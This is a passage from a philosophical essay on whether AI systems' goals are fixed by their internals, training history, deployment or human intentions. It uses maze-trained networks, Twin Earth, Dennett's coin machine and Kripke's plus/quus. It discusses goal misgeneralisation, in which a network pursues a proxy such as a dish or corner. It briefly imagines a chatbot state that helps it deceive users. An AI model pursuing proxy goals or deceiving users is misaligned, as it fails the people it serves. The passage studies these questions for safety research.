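An internalist would reject premise 2. If someone hands Ann a glass of XYZ when she is thirsty, she will drink it and ask for nothing more, so it seems odd to insist that she didn't get what she wanted. An externalist can answer that Ann might agree she had made a mistake if a chemist explained the difference to her. The externalist can't give this answer for the mouse, because nobody can explain anything to it. A language model is more like Larry, because it uses the words of a human community and people can correct it. But if it accepts every correction, including wrong ones, its agreement is poor evidence that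 it means what the experts mean.

A goal can be inside a model even if facts outside the model help fix what the goal is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this with Donald Davidson's example of sunburn. A patch of red skin is sunburn only if the sun caused it, yet sunburn is on the skin. In the same way, a state that steers the mouse can be in its network even if the state's history helps to make it a goal of reaching cheese. Inspecting the network is still useful because it can rule out many goals, such as reaching the nearest dead end.

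Anyone can make an exact duplicate of a network by copying a file, whereas exact duplicates of people are only hypothetical. The mouse's training provides an even closer counterpart to Twin Earth. If developers ran the training twice from the same random starting point, once with R_cheese and once with R_corner, every score and every adjustment would be the same, and so would the final weights. An externalist could still hold that the two networks have different goals because their training objectives differed.

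### The mouse that only notices yellow

Rajcic and Søgaard use externalism to argue against relying on a model's internals. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. In their view, the mouse can still be directed towards cheese. They compare it to a client whose therapist tells her she is really searching for recognition, and to an astronaut who believes she is flying to the Evening Star, which an astronomer tells her is Venus. They conclude that the environment partly defines an agent's goal.

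These comparisons give externalism less support than they seem to. The therapist may have noticed a desire inside her client that the client hasn't recognised. That would show that people can be wrong about their own goals, which internalists accept. The astronaut is flying to Venus whether she knows it or not, because the Evening Star is Venus. The mouse was heading for cheese throughout its training in the same undemanding sense, but it was also heading for a yellow thing and the top-right corner.

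To show that the mouse's goal is *about* cheese, we need a reason to choose cheese over yellowness and the corner. We need a similar reason to choose brass for the identical mouse that trained with lumps of brass. If the second mouse's goal is to reach brass, some relation must connect its steering state to brass and the first mouse's to cheese. The main theories of content are attempts to identify that relation.

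### The frog and the pellet

A frog snaps at flies that pass in front of it, and also at small dark pellets thrown past it. Let F be the brain state that triggers the snap. If F represents flies, the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet. If F represents small dark moving things, the frog is right about what it saw, even though the pellet isn't food.

On a simple *causal theory*, a state represents whatever causes it. Both flies and pellets cause F, so F would represent "fly or pellet", and the frog could never be wrong. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate it with a brain state that dogs normally cause but that a horse causes in bad light. They add that the causal chain from the dog to the brain has many links, including the reflected light and the retinal image, and that the simple theory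 doesn't explain why the state represents the dog rather than one of those links.

*Informational theories* appeal to correlations instead. On Dretske's early version, a state carries the information that there is a fly only if the probability of a fly, given the state, is 1. Suppose that F occurs whenever a small dark thing moves past, and that at one pond all such things are flies, while at another 5% are drifting seeds:

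| | Probability of a fly, given F | Probability of a small dark moving thing, given F |
|---|---|---|
| Pond with flies only | 1 | 1 |
| Pond with flies and seeds | 0.95 | 1 |

At the pond with seeds, F carries the information that something small and dark is moving, but not that there is a fly. At the pond with only flies, it carries both pieces of information, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

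To allow for mistakes, Dretske fixed a state's content by what the state indicated during learning. An animal that learned to snap where there were only flies could then be wrong about a pellet it met later. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, objects that real animals also make mistakes while they learn, so the correlation between a state and what it is supposed to indicate is hardly ever perfect. But if weaker correlations are enough, the theory no longer selects a single content, because the animal's state correlates to some degree with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark specks. Buckner describes this as a dilemma between definite contents and a realistic account of error.

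On *teleosemantic* theories, a state represents what it has the function of tracking, and it gets that function from selection or learning. If F helped the frog's ancestors survive by carrying information about flies, then F represents flies, and a frog that snaps at a pellet misrepresents it. Selection gives a reason to exclude pellets from F's content, since swallowing them never helped any frog. It is less clear that selection favours "fly" over "food" or "small dark moving thing", because the ancestors survived by eating food, which they found by responding to small dark moving things. Landau and Keren emphasise that on these theories a state's content also depends on the systems that use it. That may favour "food", since the frog's stomach needs food, whatever it looks like. Buckner thinks modest contents, such as "small dark moving thing", look more promising for animals that learn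 as inflexibly as frogs do.

### What the maze training selected for

The mouse's steering state responds to any yellow patch. On the simple causal theory, once the mouse has met a yellow ball, the state represents "cheese or yellow ball", so the mouse can't be wrong about either. On the strict informational theory, the state carried equally good information in training about cheese, yellowness and the corner, because the probability of each, given the state, was 1. Perfect correlations therefore don't settle the state's content in this maze, contrary to an assumption of Buckner's dilemma.

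Teleosemantics seems to do better, because properties can always occur together without selection favouring all of them. A machine that sorts coins by width might collect only silver ones, if every coin of that width happens to be silver. It still selects them for their width, and would also collect a copper coin of the same width. If the developers used R_cheese, their program checked for cheese, and moving the cheese would have moved the reward. On this reasoning, training selected the network for reaching cheese.

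If the training objective fixed what a goal is about, a mouse trained with rewards for reaching cheese would have cheese as its goal even if it had learned to go to the corner. Every time it ran past cheese in plain view on its way to the corner, it would be making a mistake about where the cheese was. Goal misgeneralisation would be almost impossible, because the goal would match the training objective whatever the network had learned.

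*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes a maze experiment that makes this hard to accept. A mouse is rewarded for collecting cheese. In all but a few training mazes, the cheese lies on a dish, so the shortest path to one is also the shortest path to the other. The experimenters encode the dish's position redundantly in the mouse's input to encourage the mouse to rely on the dish. If the mouse then ignores bare cheese and runs to an empty dish, "it wants the dish" is a much more natural description than "it wants cheese and keeps mistaking empty dishes for it". The experimenters accordingly call the dish a proxy goal.

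One could reply that selection works on mechanisms inside the network, and that a mechanism's function is to track whatever made it useful. The corner-seeking mouse earned reward through a mechanism that responds to position, so that mechanism represents the corner. This seems right, but it relies on facts about the network as well as its history. The reply is also hard to apply to the mouse that follows yellow patches. Its mechanism earned reward by responding to yellow, which worked because the yellow things were cheese. Training never separated yellow from cheese, so there may be no fact about which of them it selected for.

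Language models raise a similar problem. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, asks whether a model's activation patterns represent things such as grapefruits and governments or only words and syntax. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training a language model is the kind of selective process that teleosemantic theories require. If they are right, that would support the claim that the models' states represent something, but it wouldn't settle whether a state that helps a model predict the word "grapefruit" is about the fruit or the word.

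### Training history as the source of goals

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that a system has goals only if it has the right kind of history. He starts from Dretske's account of action, on which an animal acts when an internal state causes its behaviour because of what the animal has learned. For example, a bird that finds red pellets tasty may learn to peck whenever it is in a visual state that correlates with red pellets, partly because of that correlation. Butlin objects that AlexNet, a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, meets the same conditions without pursuing anything. It learns to answer "panda" when it is in a state that correlates with pictures of pandas.

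He therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to *instrumental value*, which is the value an action has because of what it makes possible later. AlexNet learns from *supervised learning*, in which each example comes with the right answer and one answer has no effect on the next picture. In reinforcement learning, an action changes the situation that the system faces next. Butlin illustrates this with Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

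R + γ·Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action there and γ is again the discount factor.

Suppose the mouse is two moves from the cheese, all its estimates are 0, γ is 0.9, and it corrects the whole error each time. On the first successful run, its last move earns a reward of 1. The error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the estimate for that move becomes 1. On the next run, the second-to-last move earns no reward, but its error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so its estimate becomes 0.9. The mouse now values that move because of where it leads, even though no reward has ever directly followed it. Butlin thinks this kind of learning makes it right to attribute goals to the whole system, not just functions to its parts.

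On this view, a network keeps its goals after its developers freeze its weights, because its behaviour still results from its training, but a second network trained by supervised learning to copy the mouse's every move has no goals. An interpretationist would find this hard to accept, since the two networks behave alike and the same goal predicts both equally well. Butlin also denied that language models trained only to predict the next word were agents, because their outputs didn't affect their later inputs during training. By his criterion, a language model later trained by reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks could be an agent.

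Butlin explains what it takes to have a goal, and says his paper isn't about representation. He explains a system's actions by what they contribute to greater reward. Since R_cheese, R_yellow and R_corner never differed in training, we can accept that the mouse has a goal and still not know which of the three it has.

### Externalism for machines

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, tell the story of Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit gave her a score of 550. She asks what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness. For a short conventional program that tests whether a number is prime, one could answer a similar question by reading the code, which tries to divide the number by every smaller one. But SmartCredit has about 150,000 connections, and nothing in them is obviously about credit. With different training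 data, the same initial network could have learned to assess people's politics or taste in films.

Cappelen and Dever argue that an AI system's environment and social setting, not its computations, determine what its outputs mean. Their example is SmartCredit, a neural network that produces credit scores. They compare looking inside the network for the meaning of a score of 550 to looking for the value of banknotes and gold coins in their atoms. SmartCredit learned by matching scores that human assessors had given to past customers, and Cappelen and Dever begin with this causal history to explain why its outputs are about risk.

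Cappelen and Dever also think that existing externalist theories fit humans too closely. Burge's Larry, for example, defers to doctors, but SmartCredit doesn't defer to anyone. They want to keep the general idea behind these theories and remove the details that only humans satisfy. This programme doesn't assume that an AI system's contents will match ours. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, they imagine a system that searches medical, weather and traffic records to find out why people in some community are dying younger. It might find a cause that corresponds to no human category, and even if it printed the words "high risk", it might not mean by them what we do. A mouse's goal could similarly be about something for which English has no word, such as a mixture of yellowness and closeness to the corner. But Cappelen and Dever suggest that familiar AI systems have nothing like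 desires, so applying their account to goals goes beyond what they claim.

### Where learning is heading

Buckner looks for a representation's content in the system's future learning instead of its past. His theory covers systems that predict what they will sense next and revise their representations when a prediction fails. Suppose an animal's representation currently responds to a set of features in some environment. The representation's *forward-looking content* is the property it would probably come to track better in that environment if error-correcting learning revised it.

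In his example, an animal mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck and expects it to quack. The decoy is silent, so the animal learns to give more weight to quacking and less to shape. Correcting more errors like this would make the representation track ducks more closely, so its content is "duck" even while decoys still fool the animal. The animal detects its errors by comparing what it expected with what it sensed, so no outside teacher has to specify what the representation is about.

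Learning from failed predictions could separate cheese from yellowness for a mouse that goes on learning. If the mouse expects yellow things to smell of cheese, but some of those around it are toys, it may learn to rely more on smell and less on colour. If it stays in the original mazes, no prediction will fail, so nothing will push it towards either cheese or yellowness. The maze networks are also simpler than the systems Buckner has in mind, because their learning stops when training ends.

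His theory is harder to apply to goals than to beliefs. When evidence corrects a belief, we can say that the belief was about the same thing all along and has become more accurate. But if developers retrain a corner-seeking mouse with the cheese in random places, and it ends up seeking cheese, they seem to have given it a new goal. It would be strange to conclude that the mouse had wanted cheese from the start.

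### Functions in use

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes that content depends on what people use a system for. A system has the *deployment function* of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that thing. A chatbot that people deploy to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict words. A component has the deployment function of doing something if doing it contributes to the system's function.

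The people who use a component don't need to know what it is for it to have a function. The paper's example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because its minerals form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but according to the paper, forming them was still the minerals' function because it helped the concrete do what the Romans wanted. If an owner uses a mouse to fetch cheese, and one of the mouse's states helps by tracking the cheese, then tracking cheese is that state's function. When the state leads the mouse to a yellow toy, it misrepresents the toy.

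The paper's main argument is that this suits what researchers want from interpretability. They usually want to know how parts of a model contribute to its present tasks and why they fail, whatever those parts did in training. But researchers also look for states that work against a model's task. If a chatbot's job is to help its users, a state that helps it deceive them contributes nothing to its deployment function. By the paper's definition, that state seems to have no function of its own and therefore no content, even though a safety researcher would particularly want to know what it represents.

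### A network from the swamp and a copy in a scrapyard

These accounts disagree most clearly about systems with an unusual past or a new use. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing by chance an exact duplicate of a living person. This "Swampman" behaves just like the person but has never learned anything and has no ancestors. The equivalent for our mouse would be a network with random weights that happen to match the trained network's exactly.

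Butlin accepts that Swampman would not at first be an agent. Landau and Keren report a similar answer from Nicholas Shea, who holds that Swampman's states have no settled content at first but can acquire it as he interacts with the world and learns from the results. A frozen network could never acquire content in that way. It would run to the cheese as reliably as the trained mouse without ever having the goal of getting there. That is a serious drawback for a theory of goals, at least for anyone who wants goals to explain behaviour.

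The other case could easily happen. Someone copies the trained mouse's weights into two robots. One fetches cheese in a kitchen, and the other collects brass in a scrapyard where nothing else is yellow. The table gives the most natural application of each account, though its author may not have discussed these cases:

| Account | Network with random weights that happen to match | Copy that collects brass |
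|---|---|---|
| Training history (Butlin) | no goal at first | the goal that the original acquired in training |
| Future learning (Buckner) | whatever its own learning would lead it to track | perhaps brass, if it goes on learning there |
| Deployment function | whatever people use it for | brass |
| Narrow content | yellow things | yellow things |

If training history gave the original mouse the goal of reaching cheese, the scrapyard robot has that goal too, and it is wrong about every lump of brass it picks up. Its owner would find this absurd, because the robot does just what the owner wants. Butlin says that his claims concern particular running systems and not abstract algorithms, so a copy may not inherit the original's history. But the copy's behaviour results from the same training, which is what matters on his account.

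A defender of training history could say that the robot's goal will change if it keeps learning in the scrapyard. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge held a similar view about people: if someone moved from Earth to Twin Earth without noticing, their thoughts would typically change only gradually. But if the robot's weights are frozen, there is no further learning to change its goal. Appealing to deployment functions avoids this problem, but it has the awkward consequence that if the owner sells the robot to someone who collects yellow toys, the content of its states changes on the day of the sale, even though nothing in the robot or its behaviour has changed.

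### Does any of this matter for prediction?

Fodor and McGinn objected to externalism on the ground that differences in an agent's surroundings or past don't help to explain what it does. Applied to AI safety, their objection goes as follows:

1. A network's weights, its activations and its current input determine the probabilities of its next move.
2. So internally identical networks will be equally likely to make any given move when they get the same input.
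3. A difference in content that comes only from history or surroundings therefore makes no difference to what they do with that input.
4. Prediction and safety depend on what systems will do.
5. So prediction and safety need only *narrow content*, which depends on nothing outside the system.

The kitchen robot and the scrapyard robot will behave alike in a room with cheese on the left and brass on the right, if the cheese and brass look equally yellow. Calling one of the robots a cheese-seeker won't help anyone predict which way it turns, but "it goes to yellow things" predicts the behaviour of both robots.

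According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, externalists such as Burge agree that local causes matter but think there are still good reasons to classify thoughts by the distant things they relate to. Others reply that these relations can affect behaviour indirectly. Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes, which Buckner explains, shows one way they could. The yellow patch triggers the mouse's turn to the left. The mouse's training with cheese is the structuring cause, because it explains why yellow patches make the mouse turn towards them at all.

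Training history is also useful evidence, because nobody can read a large network's goals directly from its weights, and someone who knows how developers trained it can make better guesses about what it will do. But both points are compatible with the objection, since a cause of the network's present state can be good evidence about that state without being part of what its goal is.

Another reply is that we can't say what counts as success or failure without referring to something outside the network. Shah and colleagues, for example, define goal misgeneralisation by comparing a model's behaviour with an intended goal. Suppose both robots run to a yellow toy and ignore a piece of white cheese. Inspecting their identical weights could not reveal whether either robot had succeeded. The kitchen robot may have misgeneralised, since its owner wanted cheese, but the scrapyard robot has done its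 job if the toy is made of brass.

This reply is right about evaluation, and people who ask whether a model is safe usually want an evaluation. It's also true that an observer who knows a robot goes to yellow things can't predict whether it will bring back cheese, brass or a child's toy without knowing what is in the building. But a defender of narrow content can accept all of this. We can describe the network's goal as reaching yellow things, describe the building and the owner's wishes separately, and then work out whether the robot will do what its owner wants. Shah and colleagues' definition needs an outside standard but doesn't require that standard to be the content of the robot's own goal.

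Externalism matters more when we ask whether the kitchen robot got what *it* wanted. If it wanted cheese, it was mistaken about the toy, and better sensors might fix the problem, but if it wanted yellow things, better sensors would only help it find more toys. We can sometimes tell which it wanted by watching what it does next. If it reaches the toy, fails to detect a smell it expected and searches elsewhere, it was probably using yellow as a sign of something else. A researcher could look for that expectation inside the robot. A simple maze network may have no such expectation, in which case only its history or its use could make its goal cheese rather than just yellow things.

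## How human intentions bear on an AI's goal

People's intentions make up much of a robot's history. If its designers built it to fetch cheese and its owner uses it for that, their intentions might settle whether its goal is to fetch cheese or yellow things, even though its weights can't. This would work only if people's intentions are definite enough to settle such questions, and if a person's intention can give a machine a goal. Philosophers have disputed both conditions.

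### Intentional under a description

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe argued that an action can be intentional under one description and not under another. Suppose a man is sawing a plank without knowing that it belongs to Smith. He is sawing a plank intentionally, but he isn't sawing Smith's plank intentionally. Anscombe's test was to ask him why he is sawing Smith's plank. If he says he didn't know he was, his action isn't intentional under that description.

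A person can do something that fits several descriptions while intending it under only one of them. A programmer who writes the reward function R_cheese for mazes with yellow cheese in the corner is rewarding the mouse for reaching cheese, yellow things and the corner. She intended only to reward it for reaching cheese. If someone asks why she is rewarding it for reaching yellow things, she may say she hadn't realised she was.

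Rajcic and Søgaard imagine an astronaut who is flying to the Evening Star without knowing that it is Venus. By Anscombe's test, she is not intentionally flying to Venus. When an astronomer tells her that it is Venus, she learns a new description of the place she was already heading for. She will carry on if she wanted a closer look at the bright thing in the evening sky, but she may turn round if she wanted to visit a star, because Venus is a planet. Her flight path up to then is consistent with both purposes.

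The therapist's client, who learns that she is really searching for recognition, is a harder case. Suppose she has worked late for years to get promoted. If praise without a promotion would have satisfied her, and a promotion that nobody noticed would not, she probably wanted recognition all along. But she may have had no settled tendency either way and started to seek recognition only because the therapist's suggestion appealed to her. Asking people what they really want can reveal their intentions, but it can also make those intentions more definite.

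### This one, or whatever fits

W. V. Quine pointed out in 1956 that "he wants a sloop" (a kind of sailing boat) can mean two things. There may be a particular sloop he has his eye on, or he may just want to stop being without one. If ∃x means "there is an x such that", the difference lies in where it goes:

∃x (x is a sloop, and he wants to have x)

He wants it to be true that ∃x (x is a sloop, and he has x).

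Instructions to a machine can have the same ambiguity. Suppose an owner tells her robot to bring her the cheese in the corner. Before the robot gets there, her son moves the cheddar from the corner to the table and puts brie in its place. If she wanted that particular piece of cheddar, the robot should get it from the table. If she wanted whatever cheese was in the corner, perhaps because she is clearing the corner for a new shelf, the robot should bring the brie. She may have had one of these intentions when she spoke, or she may never have considered the difference.

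### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke set out a much more general doubt about what people mean in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). It goes roughly as follows:

1. You have only ever added finitely many pairs of numbers. Suppose that all of them were smaller than 57. Someone now asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125.
2. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant *quus*, where x quus y is x + y if both numbers are smaller than 57, and 5 otherwise. If so, the answer that fits what you meant is 5.
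3. If the sceptic is wrong, some fact about you must make it true that you meant plus, and this fact must explain why you *ought* to answer 125.
4. Your past answers can't be that fact, because they fit both hypotheses. If you say that you learned to add by counting two heaps together, the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. A mental image or a feeling would also need interpreting. Your dispositions show only what you would answer, not what you should, and they include dispositions to make mistakes.
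5. So there is no fact that you meant plus and not quus.
6. The argument doesn't depend on anything special about "plus" or about the past. So nobody means anything definite by any word.

The same argument applies to the mouse's programmer. Perhaps she has always used "cheese" to mean cheese in mazes of up to 25 by 25 squares and the top-right corner in larger ones. If the sceptic is right, her intention is no more definite than the goal of the network she trained.

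Some philosophers reply that what you mean depends on how you would answer if you had unlimited time and made no mistakes. Kripke objected that we can't say what counts as a mistake without first assuming that you meant plus. Others say that plus is simpler than quus. Kripke answered that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic denies that there is a fact. David Lewis's view avoids this objection because he held that some properties and functions are objectively more natural than others, and that their naturalness is part of what makes them the ones we mean. Anyone who accepts his view has to accept this objective ranking.

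Ruth Millikan argued that evolution and learning give our rules a purpose, which sets a standard that our behaviour can fail to meet. But her reply faces the same problem as the frog case, since selection may not separate properties that always occurred together. Paul Boghossian concluded that the sceptic has shown only that we can't reduce meaning to other facts, so it may be a basic fact about someone that they mean plus by "+". Kripke found this idea mysterious, because a finite mind would somehow have to settle infinitely many answers.

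The solution Kripke found in Wittgenstein is to stop looking for a fact that makes someone mean plus. A community may say that someone means plus as long as her answers agree with theirs, and they will correct her if she says that 68 + 57 is 5. This is a good description of how people teach arithmetic, but the community has also done only finitely many sums. Dennett thought philosophers who struggled with these puzzles were doing so needlessly, because he had never believed in deeper facts about meaning.

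Each of these replies helps with networks as well as people. If naturalness rules out "cheese in small mazes and the corner in large ones" as the programmer's meaning, it also counts against that description of the network's goal. But naturalness doesn't help us choose between cheese and yellow things, which are both ordinary categories. We can find out which the programmer means by asking her or showing her a yellow toy, and she can explain why she wants cheese. A simple maze network can't answer or explain, so we have less evidence about its goal, and there may also be less to know about it.

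### What "the intended goal" leaves open

People can intend something definite even if they represent it only coarsely. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) uses Putnam's example of speakers who can't tell elms from beeches. If such a speaker points at an elm and calls it a beech, she has said something false, because she uses "beech" to mean whatever experts count as a beech. Similarly, if she orders a beech for her garden and the nursery delivers an elm, she hasn't got what she wanted, even if she never finds out.

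Experts can't always give a single answer, because what they mean also varies with their purposes. *Language Models and Externalism* (Ostertag, 2025) takes an example from the philosopher of chemistry Michael Weisberg. A chemist who asks for more water to keep a reaction warm will accept water with the usual mixture of isotopes (atoms of the same element with different masses). If her experiment is sensitive to isotopes, her colleague will take the same request to mean something more specific.

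Sometimes neither the world nor an expert settles what a person's intention leaves open. The mouse's owner, for example, may never have thought about vegan cheese and may have had no tendency to accept or refuse it. If the mouse brings her some, it has neither succeeded nor failed by the standard of her earlier intention. A claim of goal misgeneralisation is therefore only as definite as the intention against which the behaviour is judged. The claim is definite when the mouse runs past cheese to an empty corner, because its owner clearly didn't intend that.

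### A coin machine in Panama

Dennett's example of a coin-testing machine shows how people's intentions can bear on a machine's states. The machine is part of an American drinks dispenser. When someone inserts a quarter, it enters a state Dennett called Q and accepts the coin. It also enters Q when someone inserts the right kind of metal slug. Dennett held that only the intentions of its designers, owners and users make it a detector of quarters rather than of quarters-or-slugs.

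Someone then moves the machine to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints made Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and standard machines can't tell the two coins apart. The machine works as before, but different acceptances now count as mistakes:

| What someone inserts | What the machine does | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|---|
| US quarter | accepts it | correct | mistake |
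| Quarter-balboa | accepts it | mistake | correct |
| Metal slug | accepts it | mistake | mistake |

According to Dennett, even the machine's acceptance of its first balboa can count as a correct detection if the local Pepsi franchise chose the machine because it could detect balboas. If the machine arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, although people might put the machine to use straight away. Adding a memory wouldn't settle whether the detection was correct. Dennett imagined a counter that still showed 1,435,792 from ten years of service in the United States, and thought accepting the first balboa could be a correct detection even if nobody had reset the counter.

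What a state is about can therefore change while the mechanism stays the same, as with deployment functions. But the coin machine doesn't try to get quarters, whatever its owner intends. Her intentions only determine what she counts as a mistake. Likewise, if an owner wants her robot to bring cheese and it brings a yellow toy, that can be a mistake by her standard, but it doesn't show that the robot was trying to bring her cheese.

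### Are people different in kind?

Many philosophers accept Dennett's account of the coin machine because they think artefacts have only *derived* content, which comes from people, while human minds have *original* content. Dennett counted Fodor, Searle, Dretske, Burge and Kripke among them. Suppose someone moves Jones, without his noticing, to a planet where animals called schmorses look just like horses. These philosophers hold that when Jones sees one, there is a fact about whether he wrongly believes he sees a horse or correctly believes he sees a schmorse, however hard it may be to find out. Dennett thought there need be no such fact, just as there is none for the coin machine beyond how people selected it and what they use it for.

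He supported this with a story about a person who wants to hibernate until the year 2401 and builds a robot to protect her until then. His argument was roughly this:

1. The robot exists only to protect its sleeping owner, so whatever its states are about derives from her purposes.
2. To do its job, it has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans, with nobody awake to guide it.
3. Natural selection likewise produced human beings, with all their flexibility, as machines that help genes survive.
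4. So if the robot's content is derived because of where it came from, ours is too.
5. So human content isn't different in kind from the content of an artefact.

One objection to the comparison in premise 3 is that the sleeper can think about her robot and decide that it should look for sunlight and not just for bright things, while natural selection has no thoughts and can't choose between such descriptions. If derived content means content borrowed from something that already has a mind, the robot's content is derived and ours isn't. Dennett accepted that evolution leaves some questions about our content unanswered, but he took this to be a truth about people rather than a reason to reject the comparison.

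The dispute affects how far an owner's intentions can determine a robot's goal. If artefacts have only derived content, "the robot wants cheese" may just be a way of saying what people want from it. If Dennett is right, the owner's intentions influence what the robot's states are about, along with its training and present behaviour. When these conflict, there may be no further fact about which of them gives the robot's real goal.

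### Words with a history

People can tell a language model in words what they want, which the owner of a coin machine can't do. Arghal and colleagues, for example, instructed their language model to reach the goal square. Asking whether the words mean anything when the model uses them helps to decide whether the instruction gave it that goal.

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model's words might refer to things in the world because of the words' public history. They compare ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" with a student, Luke, who texts the same sentence. Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it was wrong, since Gödel proved this. Luke's message is still a false statement about Peano, not a true one about Gödel, because he learned the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. The ants' tracks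 have no such history. Luke can refer to Peano without any experience of him, so a lack of experience need not prevent a language model trained on the sentence Luke read from doing the same.

Whether the model's word refers to Peano then depends on whether the model belongs to the community in the relevant way. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model's ordinary use of language counts in favour of membership, but they don't claim to have settled the question. Membership may require an implicit intention to use words as others do, of the kind a small child has, and they leave open whether models have one. They also distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers to anything.

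Ostertag replies that a word's history can't by itself determine what the word refers to. We can explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to Putnam's XYZ by saying that H₂O was present in the word's history and XYZ wasn't. But this doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because there was oxygen wherever there was water. Ostertag argues that to explain why one thing is true rather than another, we have to cite a difference between them, and the word's history contains no such difference between H₂O and oxygen.

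Suppose every grid in a model's training marked the goal square with a G. The phrase "goal square" would then be connected historically to both a place in the grid and the letter G. The cheese and the yellow things raised the same difficulty. If a user wrote a prompt with the goal at one square and a stray G on another, the phrase's history in training wouldn't determine which square it meant, but the user's explanation in the prompt might.

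### Meaning without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that such a history is enough. They argue:

1. An expression has a particular meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions and beliefs, at least implicitly.
2. Large language models don't have these intentions and beliefs.
3. So their outputs are meaningless.

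One argument for premise 1 uses the example of a speaker, Sita, who says that a bat is stuck in the window. She believes it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes that is what she means. Most people would still judge her statement false, which suggests that her intention determined what she meant by "bat". Another argument draws on Kripke, who held that someone who picks up a name has to intend to use it as the previous speaker did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark doesn't refer to the emperor.

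To support premise 2, they point out that a model breaks text into fragments and converts these into vectors (lists of numbers). They say "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. That is true at the start of the network, but each later layer of a transformer mixes in information from the surrounding words, so the activations for "bat" in a sentence about caves can differ from those in a sentence about cricket. This removes one reason for thinking that the model couldn't mean anything, though it doesn't prove that it does.

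They also say that developers train models only to predict these fragments, called tokens, so any implicit intentions a model has are intentions to predict tokens. They are inferring what a model has learned from what its training rewarded, but a mouse trained with R_cheese need not want cheese. On their own account, a system implicitly believes something about the things in its surroundings if it contains units that correspond to those things and whose properties vary systematically with theirs. Looking for such units, of which the Othello network's representation of the board is a plausible example, is a better way to find out what a model has learned. Premise 2 is therefore partly an empirical claim about what is inside a model, and experiments could count against it.

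Hattiangadi and Schoubye have another argument that doesn't depend on these details. They imagine a community that writes the same texts as we do but means different things by them. A model trained on that community's texts would have the same weights as one trained on ours. They conclude, contrary to Lederman and Mahowald, that models aren't sensitive to whether text is intelligible. An externalist could accept that the weights would be the same and still hold that the two models' words mean different things, just as Ann's and her twin's do.

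If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a model that writes "I am going to the goal square" hasn't said anything, and readers supply the meaning themselves, as they would for tracks left by ants. They mention that a model might borrow some meaning from a user's prompt, which could give "goal square" some meaning. But a system doesn't need meaningful words to have a goal. A real mouse can want cheese without saying anything, so their conclusion about language wouldn't show that the model has no goal. Only their doubts about implicit intentions bear on goals.

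### Meaning by design

The relevant intentions may also be those of the people who built the model. Wheeler (2025) argues in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* that a model's sentences can be true or false because its designers intended it to produce true and relevant ones, and succeeded. He gives the example of his thermostat, which displays 70.3 °F. The thermostat has no intentions, but its display is true if the room is at that temperature, because its makers designed it to show the room's temperature. In another example, his bank sends messages addressed to "Samuel" to an e-mail account he shares with his son of the same name. Each message refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either when it was sent.

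Wheeler rejects the view, which he attributes to Steffen Koch, that models inherit the reference of names from the posts they trained on. He thinks training uses those posts only as data about which words follow which, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books. His evidence includes ChatGPT's answers to questions about how it works. He acknowledges that these aren't introspective reports, so they can't add much to the published accounts on which the model trained. But he accepts that training on human writing matters. He holds that if an exact copy of a model came into existence by accident, the copy would not state any truths.

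The instruction to reach the goal square fits this account well. Developers want chatbots to follow instructions, so once a user has typed this one, the model is *supposed* to reach the square. But *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* is about meaning and truth, and its thermostat example shows that a device can be supposed to do something without wanting to. A thermostat with a broken switch is still supposed to keep the room warm. Similarly, a design intention can show that a model has failed at its task if it goes after a key instead, but not what the model was trying to do.

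### Having the instruction and having the goal

A model can represent the instruction "reach the goal square" without adopting it as a goal, even if the words refer to the right square. Suppose a prompt asks the model to translate the instruction into French. The words have the same public history as before, and the model must distinguish a goal square from a goalpost to translate them well, but nobody would expect it to start moving through a grid.

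To show that the model has adopted the goal, an experimenter needs evidence that the instruction guides its behaviour. For example, if she changes the instruction halfway through, the model should stop heading for the old square unless it had another reason to go there.

Arghal and colleagues' model usually took good routes to the goal location, wherever it was, so it had probably adopted the goal of getting there for the length of the task. But it also went after useless keys, which suggests that the instruction wasn't the only influence on it. The prompt may well have *caused* the model to have the goal, but writing the prompt didn't guarantee that it would.

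### The pointers problem

Even when a model adopts a user's instruction, the instruction may not capture what she cares about. The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that capturing this is difficult even in principle, because people value things as they appear in their own picture of the world. That picture consists mostly of *latent variables*, which a person infers from what she senses but doesn't observe directly, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness.

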